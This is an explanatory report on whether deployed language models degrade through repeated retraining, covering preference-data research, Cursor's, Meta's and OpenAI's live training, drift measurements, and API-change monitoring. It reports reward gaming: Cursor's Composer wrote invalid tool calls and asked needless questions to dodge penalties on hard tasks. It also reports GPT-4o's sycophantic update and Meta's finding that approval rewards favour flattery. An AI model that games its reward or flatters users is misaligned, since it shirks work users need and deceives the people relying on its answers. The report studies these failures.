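| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When the researchers defined junk by engagement, scores generally fell as the share of junk rose. When they defined it by quality, mixing in just 20 percent good posts prevented nearly all the damage. Even training on the long, unpopular posts lowered the model's ARC-Challenge score by about 5 points, so part of the decline came from training on posts of any kind.

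Xing and colleagues also tested length and popularity separately. The model trained on short posts scored 10.0 points lower on ARC-Challenge and 16.9 points lower on RULER than the one trained on long posts. The model trained on popular posts scored 16.6 points lower on ARC-Challenge and 13.7 points lower on RULER than the one trained on unpopular posts. Popularity therefore harmed reasoning more, while short length did more harm to the model's use of long texts.

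After training on engagement junk, the model gave an answer without any reasoning first in 84 percent of its failures on ARC-Challenge. This could be a habit picked up from short posts, so the researchers tried to correct it by showing the model critiques of its answers. The model's own critiques didn't help. Six rounds of critiques from a stronger model brought the skipping down almost to its rate before the junk training, but those critiques also supplied some of the missing facts and logic, so the improvement does not prove that the model's reasoning ability was still intact.

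Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers gave the model up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models narrowed the gap with the original from 20.0 to 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge and from 22.9 to 9 points on RULER.

This experiment used continued pretraining, which teaches a model to write like the posts. In preference training, the model learns from responses rather than by imitating the prompts, so thousands of badly spelled questions need not teach it to spell badly if it learns to prefer well-written answers. Preference training that rewards short, attention-grabbing responses would be a closer parallel to this experiment.

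### Choosing preference pairs that do less harm

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, from researchers at KAIST and Microsoft, presents BALIGN, a method that gives each preference pair three risk scores and trains only on the pairs with the lowest combined risk.

The first score uses the reference margin, which compares how likely the starting model is to write each response:

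average log-probability per token of the preferred response − the same average for the rejected one.

A large positive margin means the model already favours the preferred response, so more training on the pair changes the weights without teaching much. A large negative margin means training has to overturn a strong existing tendency. BALIGN treats both as risky and, for Llama, counts positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones of the same size.

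The second score is the difference in length between the two responses. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over every token, so a longer response can have a larger total change just because it has more tokens. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The total rises by 3 for the preferred response and by 1 for the rejected one. Under DPO, this is a difference of 2 in favour of the preferred response, although the model has learned nothing about why that response is better.

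The third score measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with a collection of general tasks, giving more weight to distinctive words. The researchers expected high-scoring pairs to interfere with those tasks and to teach the model less about human preferences.

To test each score separately, they sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into five equal groups and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. They measured forgetting as the drop in the model's average benchmark score across MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K.

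| Score used for sorting | Forgetting, lowest-risk group | Forgetting, highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The reference margin and the length difference predicted forgetting, but shared vocabulary did not. Shared vocabulary did predict how well the model learned the preferences, as the highest-risk group improved by 1.67 points and the lowest-risk group by 3.80. Interference between tasks may be real, but shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether it does harm.

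The researchers then kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest combined risk, roughly 2,100 to 2,200 pairs. They compared this selection with the full dataset, a random 5 percent, and the easiest 5 percent chosen by Selective DPO. Every run was a single round of DPO that updated all the weights. The table shows forgetting in points.

| Model and training goal | All pairs | Random 5% | Easiest 5% | BALIGN 5% |
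|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 5.18 | 0.86 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 5.41 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 2.19 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 3.42 | 0.13 |

BALIGN forgot least in every case and learned the preferences about as well as training on all the pairs, or better. But much of its advantage over the full dataset came from using less data, since a random 5 percent of the pairs also caused far less forgetting. When Llama was trained on harmlessness, choosing the pairs carefully reduced the loss by only another 0.15 points. A small update is also not always proportionally safer, because the random 5 percent still caused between a fifth and a half of the loss from the full dataset.

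The easiest pairs caused two to five times as much forgetting as random ones. The model also learned more about the preferences from them, which could explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Llama learned slightly more about harmlessness with BALIGN than from the easiest pairs, but forgot only about a sixth as much. The easiest pairs may often have been ones where the starting model already favoured the right answer.

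Training Llama for helpfulness on the full dataset lowered its score on IFEval by 9.9 points and on GSM8K by 8.6, but on MMLU by only 2.6 and on ARC-Challenge by 2.1. MMLU and ARC-Challenge did not require the model to write anything, which suggests that some of the loss on the other two came from a change in how it wrote its answers. BALIGN raised GSM8K from 84.9 to 85.6 percent and limited the fall on IFEval to 2.1 points.

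### Which property matters most

The reference margin, which depends on both the responses and the model, was the best predictor of forgetting in these preference experiments. None of BALIGN's scores measures prompt difficulty. A hard prompt can produce a harmful pair of responses, and an easy prompt can produce a harmless one. For a company training on everyday requests, which responses it compares therefore probably matters more than how difficult the requests are.

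Easy prompts could still raise the risk indirectly. A capable model usually favours the correct answer to an easy question already, so pairing that answer with a wrong one may give a large positive margin. None of these studies tested whether everyday prompts produce more such pairs than hard prompts do.

There is less evidence on short, repetitive or badly written prompts. Short text did harm in the brain-rot experiment, but that experiment trained the model to write such text rather than respond to it. A range of difficulties seems to help, which is a reason to avoid repetitive data, but no experiment here tested repetition on its own or paired badly written prompts with good responses.

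A direct test of alecco's theory would apply equal-sized preference updates to two copies of the same chat model, one trained on easy prompts and the other on hard prompts. The researchers would sort prompts by how often the original model solves them, and match the two sets for length, topic and quality of writing. Throughout training, each copy would generate its own responses, and the same reward model would score them.

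Models trained on the same number of prompts could still change by different amounts, so the researchers would also need to measure each model's KL divergence from the original on a shared set of prompts and compare models with the same divergence.

They would repeat the LoRA updates for at least twenty rounds, continuing from the last version in some runs and restarting in others. After each round, the models would take hard mathematics and coding tests, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts asking for full working. A loss of 0.3 points per round would add up to 6 points after twenty rounds, which would be easy to detect with a 2,000-question test because the sampling error would be only about 1.1 points.

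If alecco is right, scores on the hard tests should fall further after training on easy prompts than after training on hard ones. If they fell equally after both, the cause would be the repeated training rather than the simplicity of the prompts. If they fell only when the test prompt did not ask for full working, the easy prompts would have changed how the model tends to answer without reducing its ability.

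## Deployed products retrained on their users' requests

Most of the experiments so far used models built for research. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have described retraining products already in use, partly on their users' behaviour. Their accounts bear on claims 1, 2 and 5, which concern how often developers update their models, how they train them and whether damage accumulates. Companies choose what to publish about their products, so these accounts are better evidence of how the companies trained their models than of how well the training worked.

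Very frequent updates seem to be unusual. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant practice as deploying a finished model that does not learn from its users afterwards. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

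Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain worked at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. (Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the editor is now called Grok Build.) Their post was about Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, Cursor released a new version of Tab and collected the data for the next training step.

The engineers explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the model should show it. With a 10 percent chance, the average is −0.15, which is worse than showing nothing.

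The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The model seems to have learned mainly to withhold poor suggestions rather than to write better code.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses a similar method to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

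The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of reward overoptimisation. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These results run against the hypothesis, but they were reported without margins of error and mostly reflect ordinary work, so they could hide a decline on hard tasks. If 2 percent of tasks were very hard and Composer's success on those fell from 50 to 25 percent, its overall success rate would fall by only half a percentage point.

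Cursor adjusts "all the model weights" in each cycle instead of using LoRA, according to Jackson and colleagues, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Composer 2's main reinforcement learning run the same way. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, but the compressed difference between one training step and the next took up only a few gigabytes. Full fine-tuning can therefore produce compact updates, which are one of LoRA's main attractions.

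The five-hour updates appear to be cumulative, since each cycle trains the version that users have just been using. At the fastest pace, a model in service for two months could receive about 290 updates. But Cursor doesn't always build a new named version from the previous one. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of the open model Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2.5 would not have inherited any weights damaged by Composer 2's live updates.

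It could still have passed through the data. Cursor and SpaceXAI later trained Grok 4.5 together, and Cursor reports that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering many kinds of user interaction. Some of those interactions would have involved earlier models.

### What Cursor tests before a release

The tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public test SWE-bench. The task descriptions are also shorter, so the model has to work out more of what the programmer wants. Testing on difficult work like this is a sensible safeguard against the decline that alecco feared.

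Composer 1 scored 38.0 percent on CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. These gains reflect everything Cursor changed between versions, including further pretraining for Composer 2, so they do not measure the effect of the five-hour updates. Jackson and colleagues report no CursorBench scores for successive live updates.

The main training runs also don't match alecco's description of training on simple prompts. Cursor gave harder tasks more weight in the later stages of training Composer 2. While training Composer 2.5, it selected and created harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the existing tasks. The live updates, however, train the model on whatever users ask.

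Cursor also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, to avoid magnifying trivial differences between equally correct answers. This should make easy tasks less harmful. In the earlier example of answers that score 2.00 and 2.01, the advantages would be −0.005 and +0.005 instead of −1 and +1.

The team also checked whether reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of problems Composer 2 could solve, as it did in some of the experiments on variety. The average score and the best score from several attempts both rose during training, so at least on coding tasks, the model did not become more reliable by losing alternative solutions.

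### Two habits that Cursor had to correct

Flaws in Cursor's reward twice taught Composer to avoid difficult work. To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, an instruction for Cursor's software to carry out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

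Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of success. A real attempt then gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 Composer gets for a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty on a risky edit by asking the user a question instead, because part of the reward depended on the code it changed. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking score worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

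Either habit could look like a loss of ability to a programmer, and both would appear mostly on difficult requests. Live training can therefore make a product worse at hard tasks without forgetting or a surplus of easy prompts. The cause here was a reward that scored failure lower than not trying.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Meta's training data was much closer to the everyday conversation in the hypothesis. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed about three to six weeks apart.

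For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations, removed near-duplicates and asked annotators to compare responses. It trained reward models on these comparisons. Training the chat model then took three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses to users' messages, mixed with other data, including examples that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1.
2. DPO on a small set of preferences, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style.
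3. Reinforcement learning, at first with an online form of DPO and later with GRPO.

Nie and colleagues do not mention LoRA. They describe fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, so new versions restarted from the base model instead of continuing from the previous version's weights, although the accumulated data carried over. The earliest versions may have started from a different model, because Meta did not release Llama 3.1 until July 2024.

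Rather than simply training on typical messages, Meta targeted the model's weaknesses by favouring reinforcement learning prompts on which its responses received low or widely varying reward scores. Recent prompts also worked better than old ones. In a live test, a model trained on conversations with the latest version increased the depth of users' engagement by 10.6 percent more than one trained on conversations with earlier versions.

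Meta compared each public version with the current one for seven days. It measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them if they used them at all). The researchers count seven of the eight public versions as improvements. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth, from V14, and 19.4 percent in depth, from V13.

V12 was the version that failed. Breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent, although a reward model trained on user conversations scored V12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted to the user data, and they recommend keeping the win rate on the user-trained reward model below 65 percent. V14 did very well with a win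 rate of 68.1 percent, so disagreement between the two reward models may be a better warning of overfitting.

### General ability under engagement training

A chatbot could become more engaging while getting worse at tasks such as mathematics. Meta also ran standard tests on most versions. The table compares an early internal version, the first public version, and the last version for which Nie and colleagues give scores. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems.

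| Test | V2, March 2024 | V8, August 2024 | V14, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| GPQA | 26.5 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| IFEval | 59.2 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 35.4 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | 80.0 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| HumanEval | 63.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| MBPP | 65.2 | 70.0 | 55.8 |

Some of the gains between V2 and V8 may have come from better starting weights, because Meta released two new generations of Llama in that period. The V8 to V14 comparison is more useful. Most scores stayed level or rose slightly over six rounds of further training for casual conversation, which is evidence against a general decline. Meta included Llama 3.1's own training data to protect these scores, which probably helped.

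MBPP is the exception, with a loss of 14.2 points. V14's score on HumanEval, which also tests Python, did not change, so the model may have written or formatted its MBPP answers differently without losing much programming ability. But HumanEval has only 164 problems and could miss a loss of several points. Meta described a process that restarts from Llama, so if the decline was real, new data or training settings are more likely causes than damage inherited through the weights.

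V7 also scored well below Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size on some tests, including MATH (50.5 percent versus 68.0). This gap resembles an alignment tax from training before release, so it cannot explain any decline that users noticed later.

A smaller experiment shows that everyday conversation can change a model's style even when the reward doesn't depend on style. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so the reward could not favour emojis. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the increase to the conversations used as prompts, because a chat model tends to copy the style of earlier messages.

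The team also found that users' reactions were a poor training target. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict approval could learn to favour flattery. Meta used predicted approval to help select fine-tuning examples, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI did use ratings as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

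The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.66, but if they make up 60 percent, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78. Changing only the weight given to ratings can therefore make training favour flattery over honesty.

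Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which normally cover mathematics and coding as well as chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

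By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. To reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This was a failure of behaviour, and OpenAI reported no loss of mathematical, coding or reasoning ability. It expected new instructions alone to remove much of the harm. Users still had good reason to say ChatGPT had got worse, because a sycophantic model is less useful to anyone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan.

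The episode supports part of claim 1. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, and admitted that it had not proactively announced this one. But it describes post-training as supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained base model followed by reinforcement learning, and says each update involves new post-training. That sounds like restarting from a base model each time, though OpenAI does not say that every update began from the same one.

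| Product | How often (claim 1) | Training (claim 2) | Starting point (claim 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | Up to every five hours | Reinforcement learning on user behaviour, with all weights changing | The latest live version, but Composer 2 and 2.5 share an earlier base |
| Meta's characters | 15 versions in about a year | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with no mention of LoRA | Llama 3.1 70B |
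| OpenAI's GPT-4o | Five major updates in about a year | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no mention of LoRA | A pretrained base model |

Only Cursor describes live updates as frequent as alecco imagined, and it rules out LoRA for them. These are three products among many, so another company could be doing what alecco described.

### Why release tests can miss a slow decline

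All three companies test new versions before releasing them widely, which should catch a sudden collapse. Small losses are much harder to see. Suppose a developer tests two versions on separate sets of n questions, and each has an accuracy of about 80 percent. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n).

At the usual 95 percent level, a difference stands out only if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error. For a difference of d, the number of questions required is therefore

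n = 1.96² × 0.32 / d².

A measured drop of one point (d = 0.01) crosses the threshold with about 12,300 questions per version. A measured drop of 0.2 points takes about 307,000, because a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many questions. With these numbers of questions, a true drop of either size would cross the threshold only about half the time, because chance would make it look smaller in the other half. Catching a true one-point drop 80 percent of the time would take about 25,100 questions per version.

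A rule that blocks only statistically significant regressions would thus allow nearly every update that lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Twenty such updates, which would take about four days at Cursor's fastest pace, would lower accuracy from 80 to 76 percent. About 800 questions would be enough to detect that loss by comparing the model after the twentieth update with the original. Developers should therefore compare each version with a fixed early version as well as the previous one.

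Meta's MBPP scores fell from 70.0 percent with V8 to 69.8, 69.0 and 66.6 percent with the next three versions. The standard MBPP test has 500 problems, so two scores in this range have to differ by nearly 6 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest of these drops was 2.4 points. The score then fell more sharply to 59.2 percent with V12 and rose to 62.6 percent with V13, which was better than V12 but still 7.4 points below V8.

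Developers can make their tests more sensitive by giving both versions the same questions. Chance then matters only for questions that only one version gets right. If 2.5 percent of answers change from right to wrong and 1.5 percent change from wrong to right, about 1,500 questions are enough to detect the one-point drop. Detecting a 0.2-point drop would still take about 38,000 questions if the same total of 4 percent of answers changed.

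A stricter rule would cause false alarms. At the 95 percent level, about 2.5 percent of harmless updates look significantly worse by chance on any one test. A company that released 290 updates in two months would get about seven false alarms, and more if it ran several tests. It might reasonably start to ignore warnings of small declines.

This arithmetic doesn't show that deployed models decline. Updates that each raise accuracy by 0.2 points are just as hard to detect, and twenty of them would add up to a 4-point improvement.

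A fixed comparison also requires a test that stays valid. Cursor regularly replaces CursorBench tasks with harder ones, so old and new scores are hard to compare unless the company reruns the earlier model on the new tasks, as it did for Composer 1 and 1.5. Test material can also leak into training data. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article about Grok 4.5, reports that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered the model's training data. Cursor withdrew the model's CursorBench scores because the leak had given it an unfair advantage. That advantage could also have hidden a decline.

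Live comparisons have the same weakness as other tests if they compare each new version only with the previous one. A company could keep a small group of users on an early version for several months, though those users would miss any improvements. Cursor also tests its models with a pinned copy of its production software, which helps distinguish a change in the weights from a fault in the software that serves them.

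Comparing a model with earlier versions reveals only changes in what the developer measures. OpenAI could have compared the April update with the first GPT-4o on every test it required for release and still missed the sycophancy, because none of those tests measured it.

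## Quality complaints and outside measurements of deployed models

People outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't inspect the weights of ChatGPT or Claude. They can send the same requests at different times and compare the responses, read what the companies publish, and ask users what they have noticed. These methods can show that a product changed, but they rarely show whether training was the cause.

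### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known outside measurement appeared in July 2023, less than two months after alecco's comment. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI still offered through its API. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

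All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. The March version would list possible factors and then state that none of them divided the number, without testing any. A model that always gives the same answer scores 100 percent on one kind of number and 0 on the other without being able to tell them apart, so the apparent collapse in accuracy was largely a change in default answer.

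Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the study, and the Harvard Data Science Review published it in 2024. With composites included in the test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent for the March version to 51 percent for the June version, which is little better than chance. The March result conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all the versions were equally bad. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognise.

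The revision also added new tasks and a closer analysis of why scores changed. In one task, the model counted happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The table shows GPT-4's scores in percent.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy numbers, when told to reason step by step | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Happy numbers, without that instruction | 27.0 | 32.0 |
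| Programs that passed as written | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Programs that passed after removal of extra text | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Multi-step questions, answered through other software | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.4 |

The June version lost almost all the benefit of being told to reason step by step, often because it ignored the instruction and gave only an answer. Its programs failed because it put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed those marks, more programs passed than in March. On the multi-step questions, formatting hurt the March version instead, because it sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the other software could not read.

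The medical exam result is the one most likely to reflect a small loss of ability. But 12.2 percent of the answers differed between versions, so the June version probably corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. In the example Chen, Zaharia and Zou give, the June version again skipped the reasoning.

GPT-4 changed considerably in three months, and anyone whose old prompts stopped working had a real complaint. But most of the measured decline was in following instructions and formats. The study had no information about how OpenAI trained the June version, so it can't confirm or rule out repeated RLHF or LoRA updates as a cause.

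### Two investigations at Anthropic

Users of Claude began reporting worse answers in August 2025. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's engineers traced the reports to three faults in the systems that ran the models:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the problem worse, and at the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent.
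- From August 25, a faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. A user who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 45 has a 30 percent chance of at least one error. In practice, the errors came in clusters because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

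Anthropic's tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The reports were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback until they became more frequent in late August.

A second wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, also had three causes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive.

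The third cause was an instruction to keep messages short, which Anthropic added on April 16. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but in a broader set of tests, the instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

None of these changes affected the API, so a programmer who sent the same task directly to the same model could still have got normal results. This is good evidence that the fault was in the software around the model and not in its weights.

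Anthropic does not blame retraining in either account. As the developer, it might prefer to report a repairable bug rather than a flaw in its training, but the accounts give specific dates, models and mechanisms, and in the second Anthropic admits that it knowingly gave up some quality for speed. They are good evidence about these two episodes, but not about complaints that Anthropic did not investigate or about other companies. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, for example, did follow new training.

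Both times, users were right that something had got worse, and they noticed before it showed up in the company's tests. They could not have worked out the cause from the answers alone, because a model that loses its own reasoning to a software bug gives answers much like those of a model that has lost some ability.

### Monitoring a model with one letter

Testing a model's abilities every day is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper way to detect changes. They send a model the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the token itself.

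These numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because they depend on the hardware and on which other requests a server handles at the same time. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over several requests and compare two periods using

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|.

If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −2.0 to −1.6, S is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. The test for whether chance could explain this mixes the requests from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much.

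In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one conversation. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking it 100 algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider runs a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints (15 percent). All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which outside companies often host. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

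S measures how far the probabilities moved, but not whether the answers became better or worse, so a detected change is not necessarily a decline. New weights, compression to save memory, different chips or a new hidden instruction could raise S. In one case, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system split up text. The researchers asked several providers about suspected changes. Nebius replied that it made changes regularly but could not give details, and none of the others confirmed a cause.

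The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that a model stayed the same. To avoid false alarms, the researchers compared each day's results with the next day's and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. A company could make many smaller updates without triggering an alarm, even if together they changed the model a lot. As with release tests, comparing results with a fixed early period would catch slow drift better.

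LoRA updates were the hardest to detect in the laboratory. One step of LoRA moved the weights of a small model about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning. But both methods used a learning rate of 0.000001, which is very low for LoRA. A LoRA update strong enough to change a product noticeably would probably be easier to detect.

The monitoring was also limited to APIs. It suggests that OpenAI's API models were stable during those months, but the model behind ChatGPT could have changed separately.

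*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method for detecting changes in a model using only the text of its replies. It does not need log-probabilities, which the researchers could get from only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. The method looks for prompts where two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then alter which one appears.

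None of these methods replaces tests of ability, which *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes as informative but expensive to repeat across many models. One volunteer-scale project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper approach is to monitor continuously for any change and run mathematics and coding tests only when the monitor raises an alarm.

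### What developers disclose

Outside tests would be easier to interpret if companies reported what they had changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They call a change silent if it materially affects what users experience but the company does not publicly link it to a named version and date.

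All nine companies use dated or numbered versions, and eight publish release notes. But only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Many of the nine also offer general names that can point to different versions over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Only two publish a central list of the dated version each general name currently points to.

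Chatbot users get even less information. Of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated version its chatbot is using. None of the nine companies lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one described in a published safety evaluation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that even a model with a dated name may not have the same configuration as it did a month earlier.

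Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or might discourage it. Researchers who want to check for a decline may therefore lack both the information they need and clear permission.

These findings explain why claims 1 to 3 are hard to check, but they aren't evidence that the claims are true. A company could disclose very little and never retrain its model on user requests. Abraham and Bucknall scored documents rather than behaviour, and one person did the scoring, although a co-author later audited the evidence. In July 2023, the programmer Willison (2023) treated disclosure and decline as separate issues, doubting that GPT-4 had declined but strongly criticising the lack of release notes.

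### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

Complaints have continued in late 2026. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported on a poll that the technology site Android Authority opened in mid-October on whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of more than 1,200 voters, over 60 percent thought it had, just under 20 percent thought it hadn't, and 14.6 percent weren't sure.

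The poll shows that many readers were unhappy, but not how common that view was among Gemini users. People who feel strongly are more likely to vote. If 20 percent of readers thought Gemini had got worse, but they were six times as likely to vote as everyone else, they would cast 60 percent of the votes.

The invitation may also have attracted dissatisfied users. It was headlined *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (2026), and in it Walker called Gemini "horrendous" as a voice assistant. Google had also just announced new limits on its free and cheapest plans, which could annoy people without making the model less capable.

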